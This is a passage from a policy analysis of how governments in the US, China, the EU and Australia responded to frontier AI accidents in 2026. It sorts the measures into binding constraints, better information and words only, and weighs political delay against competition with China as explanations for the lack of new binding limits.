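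Australia had a direct grievance because the breached Medicare files belonged to its government. It can regulate what foreign developers sell to Australians, but it can't inspect the tests they run in the United States. Making those tests safer is mainly up to the developers and the US government, which did not suffer the breach.

### Two readings of the same five months

Hazard analysis distinguishes responses that improve a controller's information from those that add a safety constraint. The table groups the main responses into these two categories and a third for statements that do neither.

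| Response | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's September remarks | Words only | He later softened them |
| FTC inquiry | Better information | Confirmed in September |
| White House Accord | Words, with some information if auditors' findings reach officials | Signed, no legal penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | Better information, if it leads to reporting | Report due in 2027 |
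| AI Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills | Binding constraint and better information | Not passed |
| State limits on data centres | Binding constraint, on a different hazard | Approved by voters |
| Rule on renting chips to Chinese companies | Binding constraint, on the rival | In force since 19 November |
| Chinese framework and planned law | Words so far | Framework published, law announced |
| Chinese developers' safety reports | Better information, voluntary | Several published |
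| EU powers over frontier developers | Binding constraint | In force, but planned before the accidents |

No response in the table is a new binding limit on frontier developers that a government adopted because of the accidents.

The delay can be read as the usual pace of politics. Congress took five months to change the aviation regulator's priorities after the ValuJet crash, and more than two years to tighten the rules on delegation after the first 737 MAX crash, even though both crashes killed many people. Less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. In that time the president had gone from calling the danger a hoax to saying he didn't mind guardrails, and his officials had begun to consider compulsory reporting. The new Congress had not yet met. Some of its incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own authority,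 as Lau and colleagues note, which is an ordinary cause of delay.

On the other reading, competition with China still limits how far the government will regulate AI. Trump accepted guardrails only if they would not put the country behind China. The Accord is not binding, and the binding federal rule that did appear in November restricts Chinese companies' access to chips. That rule shows the administration can write and enforce complicated rules within its existing powers, so slowness alone does not explain the lack of binding guardrails.

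How much a measure would slow developers helps to show whether fear of China or something else is holding it back. Reporting incidents takes little of a developer's time, so fear of China is a poor reason to refuse to require it. If that fear were the only obstacle, the administration could have asked Congress for a reporting duty in July. Dislike of regulation, lobbying or ordinary delay must explain part of the wait. Because reporting would slow developers so little, a reporting law in 2027 would not show that the government had put safety above winning. A long compulsory test or a real power to suspend training would be much better evidence, because either could reduce the United States' lead.

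Utah may provide an early test of the less demanding kind. In February, before the accidents, the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and considered it "unfixable". The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). It passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate. Fiefia has since won a Senate seat and plans to reintroduce the proposal next session.
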